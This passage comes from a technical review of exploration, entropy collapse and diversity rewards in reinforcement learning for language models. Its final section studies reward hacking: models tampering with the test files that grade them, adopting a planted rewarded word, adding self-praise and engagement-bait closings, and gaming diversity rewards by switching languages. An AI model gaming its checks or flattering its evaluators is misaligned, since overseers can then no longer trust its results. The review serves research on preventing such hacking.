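1. It generates many pairs of responses from the base model and asks for scores only when a pair differs in a way that the scored pairs don't yet cover. The number of scores stays bounded however many pairs it generates.
2. It fits a reward model to those scores. It then generates more responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, treating the estimate as zero wherever the scored pairs give too little support.
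3. It has the kept responses scored, refits the reward model and repeats the second step.

This approach needs few scores and, up to polynomial factors, only as much generation as the lower bound requires. It has no optimistic bonus. It explores by generating widely and choosing what to score, much like active selection of pairs, and its reward model is cautious about anything unfamiliar. The work is theoretical, and the guarantee applies only to the simplified class of models.

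Searching step by step can greatly reduce the computation needed to generate a good response. Suppose a good response takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Sampling whole responses produces a good one about once in $10^{30}$ tries, but an algorithm that can return to a partial response and retry the next step has a one-in-two chance at each step. Foster and colleagues give such an algorithm, under the stronger assumption that the optimal policy can be written as a simple model of each next step.

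Whether a bonus is worthwhile therefore depends on how rare good responses are. If the base model writes one in every ten samples, ordinary sampling finds it quickly. If it writes one in a trillion, a bonus is unlikely to find it either, unless what the model learns from other responses happens to make good ones more likely. A bonus can help most between these extremes, when generating a thousand responses is affordable but having people compare them all is not.

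One of the GEB experiments fits this account. Li and colleagues wanted mathematics problems that the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, seldom solves, so they removed those it could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. Each training pair had one correct and one incorrect solution, as checked by a program. The share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, rose from 56.9% with DPO to between 61.9% and 62.8% with GEB, a larger gain than GEB achieved in most of the chat tests. The checker also removed the main risk of looking for unusual answers, since a wrong solution could not win a comparison against a correct one.

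## Keeping the model's samples varied during policy updates

An exploration bonus pushes the policy towards answers with few labels, but ordinary reinforcement learning updates tend to narrow its samples again. An update mostly reinforces responses the policy already gave often, because those fill most of the batch. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that this narrowing compounds, because each update samples from a policy that the previous one has already narrowed.

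The most cited measurements come from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained eleven open models on reasoning tasks with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual improvement. A simple curve linked performance $R$ to entropy $H$:

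$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the run. Performance reaches its ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues conclude that training improves performance by using up entropy and stalls when none is left.

The curve does not prove that low entropy causes the stall, since a model that has learned most of what it can from its training problems would also have low entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that entropy fell almost to zero early on with one of them, GTPO, but models of 3 and 7 billion parameters trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems. Methods that kept more entropy did not consistently do better.

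### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues also explain the fall, and *CE-GPPO* (2025) writes out the derivation. At each point in a response, the policy gives token $a$ a probability $p_a=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$, where the numbers $z_a$ are called logits. The entropy at that point is $H=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$. Differentiating it shows that raising one logit slightly changes the entropy at the rate $-p_a(\log p_a+H)$. The average of $\log p_a$ is $-H$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability is above average. Small changes $\Delta z_a$ to all the logits therefore give

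$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a p_a(\log p_a+H)\,\Delta z_a=-\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\Delta z_a)$$

A policy-gradient update with step size $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta\,p_aA_a$ on average, where $A_a$ is the token's advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\sum_a p_a^2(\log p_a+H)\,A_a$$

Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely also earn above-average reward.

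Suppose an explanation of autumn leaves can start in three ways, each a single token. The policy starts with chlorophyll 60% of the time, shorter days 30% and frost 10%. The first two earn a reward of 1 and frost earns 0, so the advantages are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9. The three terms change the entropy by $-0.014\eta$, $+0.003\eta$ and $-0.013\eta$, a total of about $-0.024\eta$. Nearly half of the reduction from the two negative terms comes from making frost, the wrong answer, less likely, which is what training should do. If frost had earned 1 and the other two 0, the entropy would have risen by $0.024\eta$.

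Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was positive for most of training, as expected when a model's likely tokens are mostly good. The formula allows entropy to rise whenever rare tokens do better than common ones, so *ENVS* goes too far in concluding that online policy-gradient training cannot raise entropy without a bonus. The formula also treats each logit as separately adjustable, although in a real network an update to one token changes others too. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version that includes this effect.

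### From checked answers to preferences

Almost all of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards. The derivation should also apply to preference training, because it uses only probabilities and advantages, whatever the source of the reward. Learned rewards may even narrow the policy for longer. When every sampled answer to a mathematics problem is correct, all the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on the update. Learned scores almost never tie, so training keeps favouring whichever good answer scores slightly higher.

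GRPO, a common algorithm, can amplify noise in a learned reward. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00, their advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 2, 3, 1 and 2 would give the same advantages. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left out the division when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its number of distinct answers to open-ended requests rose slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28. On mathematics, where the rewards contain no noise, leaving out the division made little difference.

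The link between entropy and performance is much less likely to carry over to preference training, because a reward model may overrate an unusual wrong answer that a checker would reject. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that minor changes in wording can substantially alter a reward model's scores. The true reward can also peak and then fall while the policy still has plenty of entropy, so Cui and colleagues' curve cannot predict the true reward's ceiling. Entropy may also collapse at a different speed, since preference training usually keeps a KL penalty and their experiments had none.

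### Entropy bonuses and stronger penalties

The oldest remedy in reinforcement learning is to add the policy's entropy, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the objective. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *PrAg-PO* that this has brought language models little benefit, which earlier work attributes to the enormous number of possible responses. The bonus rewards any spread of probability, even over nonsense. If a policy that is certain of its next token moves 1% of its probability evenly onto 50,000 others, its entropy rises from 0 to 0.16. This is a large increase, given that one model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) averaged only 0.37 before training. If the policy did this at every step, a 1,000-token response would contain about ten stray tokens. A fixed weight also doesn't adapt as entropy changes during the run, so some methods adjust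 the weight to keep entropy above a chosen level.

The other obvious remedy is a stronger KL penalty. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *ARMOR*. They trained the model on mathematics until its accuracy on a separate test was about to decline, then continued with different values of the penalty weight $\beta$, using the best checkpoint as the reference model. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. At $\beta=1$ the model stayed stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance decline quickly.

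This may be because raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL divergence, which the penalty measures, while the forward divergence fell much more slowly. The forward divergence grows when the policy drops the reference model's responses. Huang and colleagues therefore add one correct response from the reference model to every group of samples and adjust the objective to account for the mixture, which prevented the decline. In preference training, no checker could confirm that the added response is good, but a developer could use a response that people had already preferred.

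Lu and colleagues vary the instructions instead. During training, they pair each problem with a template picked at random from a set of 13 or 35, and reward the model for following the template's format. One template, for example, asks the model to check its work. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for GRPO and 44.1% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and it collapsed much later. Without the format rewards, the model ignored the templates and collapsed early. The method doesn't require a checker, so it could be tried with preference pairs in which both responses follow the same template.

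### Changing the clipping

Many algorithms reuse each batch of samples for several updates. To keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch, PPO (which GRPO builds on) tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. If a token has a positive advantage, the update stops rewarding further increases once the ratio passes $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$. If it has a negative advantage, the update stops rewarding further decreases once the ratio falls below $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$. Both $\epsilon$ values are usually 0.2. A token with a positive advantage and a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2% per batch, while one at 85% can rise to 100%.

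*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy by restricting increases in token probability, while the lower limit raises entropy by restricting decreases. Developers can therefore preserve entropy by loosening the upper limit, as DAPO does by raising $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28.

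Petrenko and colleagues prove that if all the ratios stay within the limits, entropy cannot fall below $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ times its old value. This guarantee is weak over a whole run because the losses can compound. With $\epsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$, ten batches could remove 89% of the entropy without violating the bound.

Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding can undo the effect of the limits. Training software often stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format called BF16, which makes the measured ratios too high on average. Promising tokens then reach the upper limit too early, and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late. DAPO's entropy had collapsed on a tool-use task, but it rose quickly with higher-precision calculations and a different 16-bit format. They suggest that rounding may have caused some published cases of entropy collapse.

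Cui and colleagues' own remedies act only on the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, from verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
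| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Other developers have had mixed results with Clip-Cov. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent on which it succeeded after several other remedies had failed. It was applied to two tokens in every 10,000, and entropy fell slowly from 0.73 to 0.64. This slight narrowing improved accuracy on simple questions. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of the methods compared at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Once nearly every response failed, the rewards no longer differed and Clip-Cov had few tokens to act on, so the run never recovered.

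### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that measure entropy during training and adjust the updates accordingly. REPO changes the advantage of each token:

$$A_{\text{REPO}}=A-\beta_sL$$

Here $L$ is the token's log-probability minus the average, which is the bracketed term in the derivation, and $\beta_s$ is a weight unrelated to the KL penalty. A positive weight raises the advantage of rare tokens and lowers that of common ones. REPO-R, the version tested, sets the weight to $\zeta|A|$. At $\zeta=0.05$, a rare token with $L=-3$ has its advantage raised from 1 to 1.15, or from −1 to −0.85, so training discourages rare mistakes a little less.

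After each iteration, the method doubles $\zeta$ if entropy is below its initial level and halves it if entropy is above that level. The sign of $\zeta$ can also flip, which lets the method reduce entropy when it gets too high. ADAPO applies the same idea to clipping by moving DAPO's upper limit up or down by 5% at a time, between 0.2 and 0.32.

Qwen3 models were trained on AppWorld, a set of tool-use tasks checked by programs, and the smaller model was also trained on competition mathematics. Models trained with GRPO lost almost 90% of their entropy. REPO-R kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO did the same relative to DAPO. Runs that kept more entropy throughout training generally ended with higher accuracy, though entropy in the last few steps mattered little to the result. The link between entropy and accuracy was clearer on AppWorld than on mathematics.

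REPO also helped when models were trained on one task and then the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with REPO still had enough variety to explore. This matters for preference training because developers usually run several stages in a row, and a model whose answers become less varied in one stage starts the next with fewer kinds of answer to compare.

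The best AppWorld score, however, came from a run that used neither REPO nor ADAPO. It used RLOO, which draws new samples for each update, and the more precise 16-bit format, and it solved 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. REPO and ADAPO are more useful when developers reuse samples to save time. One version of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus, so such bonuses may have performed poorly partly because their weights were fixed.

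### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer can also let entropy fall and step in only when the narrowing seems to be doing harm. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, do this for a 9-billion-parameter research agent that may use up to 75 rounds of tool calls per question. With $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ as the recent averages of entropy and answer score at update $u$, their rule detects a collapse when

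$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u\ge\delta_H\quad\text{and}\quad|\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}|\le\delta_a$$

hold for several checks in a row. Here $w$ is the number of updates between the two averages, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_a$ are chosen thresholds. A fall in entropy while the score is still improving does not trigger the rule. After a collapse, the training program restores the model and the optimiser from an earlier checkpoint, strengthens the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-6}$.

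In their main run, they went back to step 20 and started a new branch with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. Entropy eventually recovered, and the new branch reached a higher validation score than the original. This is a single case covering five training steps, and because both settings changed at once, the contribution of each is unknown. A language model produced the scores by comparing each answer with a known correct one.

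The rule could miss the most harmful collapses when the reward is learned and there are no correct answers to check against. If a policy narrows onto an overrated answer, its learned reward keeps rising instead of leveling off. A developer would need to apply the second condition to a separate measure of quality, such as new human comparisons.

### Novelty search and quality-diversity

Entropy controls act on tokens, and a policy can spread its probability over many tokens while expressing one idea. Other methods reward whole responses for being different. Outside language models, this idea goes back at least to 2008, when Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search. Their best-known example is a simulated robot that must find its way through a maze. Rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal leads them into a dead end beside it. Novelty search ignores the goal and favours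 robots that finish far from where others have finished, so the population spreads through the maze until some robots reach the goal.

Novelty alone is a poor guide for text, which can be different and useless in endless ways. Quality-diversity methods therefore look for good solutions of many kinds. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, divides solutions into cells according to their behaviour and keeps the best one in each. For example, if each cell held one kind of explanation for why leaves change colour in autumn, a better explanation based on chlorophyll would replace the previous one without removing the best explanation based on shorter days.

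MAP-Elites keeps an archive of separate solutions, but a language model is a single policy, so training methods have to build competition between kinds of answers into the reward.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, adapts GRPO to reward diversity as well as quality. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and a trained classifier judges which of them mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. Its reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity.

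Four jokes about programming illustrate the diversity measure. Two of them use the same pun on "bug", so each differs from only two of the other three jokes and has a diversity of 2/3. The remaining two jokes each have a diversity of 1. The quality scores in this table are invented to show the effect on training.

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage from reward |
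|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the bug pun | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.25 | +0.1 |
| B: the same pun, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.25 | +0.1 |
| C: a different, good joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| D: a different, poor joke | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.4 |

Ordinary training would mostly reinforce the pun, whereas DARLING reinforces C most and still discourages D. But this result depends on where zero is set on the quality scale. Adding 2 to every quality score would give A, the good pun, a reward of 1.93 and D, the poor joke, a higher reward of 2.1. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer has to choose one before multiplying.

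Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 ordinary user prompts with a learned reward. Language models assigned the scores in the first three columns of results. The third column is a rating from a creative writing test, and the last is the number of answers that differ in meaning.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers |
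|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | not reported | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |

DARLING also omits the division by the standard deviation, so the third row is the fairest comparison. DARLING scores 2.6 points higher than that row on AlpacaEval and only slightly higher on Arena-Hard, but it produces more than twice as many distinct answers. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31 under GRPO and rose to 4.26 under DARLING. The classifier used in training and the one that counted the distinct answers were trained on the same human judgements, so some of the increase could come from exploiting errors the two classifiers share.

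One example suggests that training with DARLING can add unwanted explanation as well as variety. A user asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named three different shops in four answers, but added a long justification to each.

In mathematics, a wrong answer has a quality of 0, so its reward is 0 however unusual it is. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of competition problems. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.5 and 1.9 points respectively, and the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points. The single-attempt gain is more surprising, because variety among answers doesn't help a model that has only one attempt. It suggests that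 training with more varied samples led to better solutions.

### Other ways to define and reward variety

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a count-based bonus to final answers. Mathematics problems have a limited number of plausible answers, so counting works for them even though it fails for whole responses. Before the developer's chosen weight is applied, a new answer earns a bonus of 1, and an answer the policy has given 100 times earns 0.1. Wrong answers also earn the bonus, so that the policy tries them and rules them out. A policy could collect the bonus by attaching random numbers to the same reasoning, so the method leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update and changes only the reasoning that led to the answer. The bonus fades as answers recur, whereas DARLING's diversity term depends only on the current group and so keeps rewarding variety throughout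 training.

Another approach measures the diversity of a whole group of responses with a determinant. The similarities between the responses' embeddings form a matrix with ones on the diagonal, and its determinant shrinks as the responses become more alike. For two responses with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 0.36 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.96 at 0.2. A single exact duplicate makes it zero, however varied the other responses are. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) criticizes DQO, a method of this kind, for giving every response in a group the same diversity reward, including the duplicates. A shared reward would cancel out in an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares responses only with others in their group.

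*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer in several numbered roles. The system prompt contains only an instruction such as "You are role 3", with no description of the role. For each prompt, the model writes one response in each of six roles. A response's diversity reward is its distance from the most similar of the other five, so training pushes each role toward its own kind of answer. Users who want a single ordinary answer can leave the role out.

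The average distance between Qwen3-8B's responses rose from 0.164 to 0.419 across four tests of creative writing and scientific ideas when the model answered without a reasoning step. DivPO reached 0.271, and the better of two DARLING runs reached 0.312. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, measured without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different ones, more than twice as many as before. Using numbered roles without the training produced much less variety, as did training with a quality reward alone.

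The paper's own examples show that responses can share a new pattern even when the distance is large. Asked for a book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles chose six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

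### Diversity rewards can be hacked too

A diversity reward gives the policy another target to exploit, because it is usually easier to write a different response than a good one. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. On mathematics problems, the policy learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, and its accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly below GRPO's. Diversity rewards based on meaning are harder to exploit in this way, but *Forty Shades of Blue* also needed penalties for length and for using the wrong language.

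Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, reduce the problem by paying the reward only for correct answers. Their method, DIVER, measures how much a solution's wording or formulas differ from those of the other solutions in its group:

$$r'_i=r_i+\lambda\,d_i\,I(r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if solution $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, $d_i$ is the solution's diversity, and $I(r_i)$ is 1 only if the solution is correct. DIVER also caps the diversity reward and reduces its weight $\lambda$ during training.

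Restricting the diversity reward to correct solutions matters most on hard problems. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong, ordinary GRPO gives them equal rewards and the group has no effect. If wrong solutions could also earn a diversity reward, it would be the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation would make even a tiny bonus affect the update as much as a full-sized reward. The policy would then learn to write unusual wrong solutions.

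When Hu and colleagues gave the diversity reward to all solutions, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the reward only to correct solutions avoided both problems. Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the diversity reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but in their derivation the total reward for a response includes its final diversity, so two equally correct solutions can earn different rewards. The protection therefore comes mainly from restricting the reward to correct solutions and from the cap.

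With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three versions of DIVER averaged 42.3% to 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit and 41.8% for a method based on Cui and colleagues' covariance. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the best version of DIVER scored 58.8% and the covariance method scored 56.0%. With 32 attempts per problem, DIVER solved 50.0% of a set of recent competition problems at least once, 6.7 percentage points more than the covariance method.

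### Replacing correctness when there are only preferences

An explanation of autumn leaves can be partly right, and a poem cannot be right at all. MoDA substitutes a quality gate based on a reward model. Before training, the initial model writes five responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the gate is set at

$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the lowest, highest and average scores, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the gate is. If the scores are 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the gate is at 0.6. A new response must score at least 0.6 to earn any diversity reward. Comparing each response with others to the same prompt avoids the problem of the missing zero, because adding a constant to every score moves the gate by the same amount.

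The gate helped in the paper's tests. Simply adding quality and diversity, with a large weight on diversity, increased variety but lowered accuracy when the model answered in its roles. However, the gate did not fully protect quality. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA raised the average distance between responses on one creative test from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. This can happen when the gate is set near the quality of the initial model's weaker answers, because a response just above the gate earns the full diversity reward.

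A stricter gate would not correct the reward model's mistakes, because an overrated answer passes as easily as a good one. One untested option is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score before applying the gate, as the pessimistic methods for offline data do. With the gate at 0.6, an answer with an estimated score of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would pass if the penalty were one standard deviation (leaving 0.8) but fail if it were two (leaving 0.5). Like those methods, this rule would exclude some excellent answers.

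Developers can also check parts of a response, such as its language, length or factual claims, and withhold the diversity reward if a check fails. For qualities that no program can check, the closest substitute for a correctness check is to have a judge compare an unusual answer with an ordinary one from the reference model. The policy would earn the diversity reward if the unusual answer did about as well. It shouldn't have to win clearly, because labellers tend to favour familiar text. A single comparison gives little information about a near-tie, and even 25 comparisons leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points in the estimated win rate. These comparisons would be practical for only a small sample of answers, so developers would have to use the results to correct the reward model that scores the rest.

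## Whether more exploration reduces or increases reward hacking

Exploration bonuses, diversity rewards and entropy controls all make a policy write more unusual responses, and those are the ones a reward model is most likely to misjudge. The reward model can learn to score an overrated response correctly if somebody labels it, but otherwise the next update makes that response more common.

### The case that exploration reduces hacking

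An error that makes the reward model overrate a response does no harm until the policy starts producing that response. But the error remains, and new prompts or a later training stage may lead the policy to produce the response after labelling has ended. Exploration exposes the error earlier, when the response is still rare and a few labels can correct its score.

In the earlier three-answer example, the overrated rare answer C made up 94% of the optimal policy's output at $\beta=0.02$. If labellers compared C with the other answers often enough to bring its score down to its true reward, its share at the same $\beta$ would fall to about one in 650 billion. Labellers can only make these comparisons if the policy generates C.

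Repairing a flawed reward may not take many preference labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction to it. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this took substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch, because fixing the reward for a few actions can be enough.

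The clearest evidence that fresh labels stop reward hacking comes from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons, most simulated from the game's score, and kept adding comparisons of each agent's latest play. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

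Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. In no game did a new agent trained on a finished, frozen reward model do significantly better than the agent trained while labels kept arriving, though a finished model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. When labels kept arriving during training, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily.

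One possible explanation is that the labels had corrected the reward model only for the kinds of play that the first agent tried, and the new agent tried others. The experiment varied the labelling, not the amount of exploration, so it supports only the part of the argument about correction.

### The case that exploration increases hacking

When the reward is frozen, finding an error cannot lead to a correction. Call a response an exploit if the reward model scores it far above its true reward. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's responses to a prompt are exploits, the chance that $n$ samples include at least one is

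$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an exploit makes up one response in 1,000, the chance of sampling it at least once is 1.6% with 16 samples and 63% with 1,000. An exploration bonus can also raise this chance without extra samples. If the bonus raises the exploit's share to one in 100, the chance with 16 samples is 15%.

A wider search also finds more answers that are excellent, and these compete with the exploits. But the learned score ranks both, so an exploit that is overrated enough will rank above an excellent answer.

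Narrow sampling often only delays the discovery of an exploit. If training samples 16 responses to the same prompt on each of 60 passes, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once is 62%, provided its frequency stays the same. Some exploits, such as a flattering phrase, work on almost any prompt, so a single batch of 64 prompts with 16 samples each has a 64% chance of including one. Extra exploration therefore adds the most risk when exploits are specific to one prompt or so rare that ordinary sampling would miss them for a whole run.

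Best-of-n sampling can isolate the effect of searching more widely, because the number of candidates can change while the policy and the reward model stay the same. In Yu and colleagues' test on hard reasoning tasks, described earlier, sampling more candidates made accuracy collapse. But the policy isn't trained in such a test, so the result can't show how exploration affects a training run.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) suggests that a model may avoid an exploit because it hasn't learned to try it. In this testbed, models can tamper with the files that determine whether their answers pass. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone and tampered at a peak rate of about 60%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned it only after fine-tuning on examples, but then reached about 96%. The fine-tuning may have made tampering common enough for reinforcement learning to find and reinforce,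 although the two models also differ in size.

The larger model always edited the test file. It hacked 96.3% of the time when it chose the most likely token at each step, and 85.0% of the time when it sampled at random. Random sampling can therefore reduce hacking once a policy has settled on an exploit, but a reward that still favours the exploit will discourage the alternatives.

Limiting how a model can change also delays hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with a deliberate loophole in the reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, mostly through the loophole. The true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. Deng and colleagues then restricted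 the updates to a few directions they had measured during brief supervised training on clean data. In the strictest version, the model did not reach the hacking stage within 400 steps, and the true reward after two passes was 0.514.

This fits the claim that a policy finds more exploits when it searches more freely, but the restriction came from clean data, so it also contained information about the true task. Deng and colleagues did not vary how widely the policy sampled.

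### A planted exploit

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested how quickly two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model exploited a known flaw. One version wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the other answered directly. Both were trained against a fixed reward model, with a bonus of half a standard deviation for any response containing the word "absolutely". The table shows the share of responses that contained it.

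| Training step | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model exploited the bonus about 30 steps sooner. Reasoning may increase exploration, since it can lead a model to an answer by many routes, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not measure exploration, so the result doesn't show that exploration speeds up hacking. Neither model seems to have had trouble finding the exploit. Each update used 512 responses, so at the starting rates about five of the reasoning model's responses would have contained the word, compared with about 15 of the other model's. The reasoning model seems to have adopted the exploit sooner because the updates reinforced the word more quickly.

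Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for habits that the ordinary reward model encouraged without a planted bonus. Training lengthened both models' responses by about 170 words. The direct model added 6.8 bullet points per response, compared with 3.1 for the reasoning model. The reasoning model had larger increases in closing offers meant to keep the user talking (23 percentage points compared with 18) and in praise for its own answer (22 compared with 11). These habits may be harder to correct than the planted word, because a labeller may well be impressed by an answer that describes itself as comprehensive.

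### Whether correction can keep up

Whether exploration helps or harms depends on whether new labels arrive, how quickly they change the reward model, and whether labellers recognise the exploit.

As the policy produces an exploit more often, labellers see it more often in the new pairs they compare. Suppose they compare 64 random pairs of the policy's responses in each batch. An exploit that makes up one response in 1,000 appears in a pair about once every eight batches. When it makes up 10% of responses, it appears in about 12 pairs per batch. Choosing pairs that the reward model is uncertain about could show labellers the exploit sooner, but only if the exploit is among the things it is uncertain about.

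There may be little time to react to reward hacking once it starts. In the planted test, the reasoning model went from using the word in 15% of its responses to 96% within 30 updates. A reward model refitted after every batch would have been refitted about 30 times in that period. One refitted every 400 batches, as in the periodic algorithm that Asghari and colleagues tested, would probably not have been refitted at all. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, because timely feedback could otherwise be too expensive.

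Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied slow correction in language models by training a new reward model before each of four rounds of policy training. Each round trained a small policy for 6,000 steps. To produce the data for each new reward model, a larger reward model stood in for human labellers and compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the true reward turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, provided each round restarted the policy from the initial model. Training the reward model on both old and new comparisons worked better than using only the newest. Some over-optimisation remained, and the gains shrank after three rounds.

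When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to the fall in entropy during the longer training. A corrected reward model can penalise an exploit, but the policy still has to sample something better before an update can reinforce it. This is a reason to preserve variety in the policy's samples even when labels arrive regularly. Restarting from the initial model is one way to do so.

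More labels do not help if labellers prefer the exploit. Suppose they choose a bad but confident answer over a good one 60% of the time. The standard objective amplifies this majority preference just as it would amplify one for the better answer. Exploration would then help the policy find answers that labellers misjudge, and faster updates would reinforce the mistake sooner.

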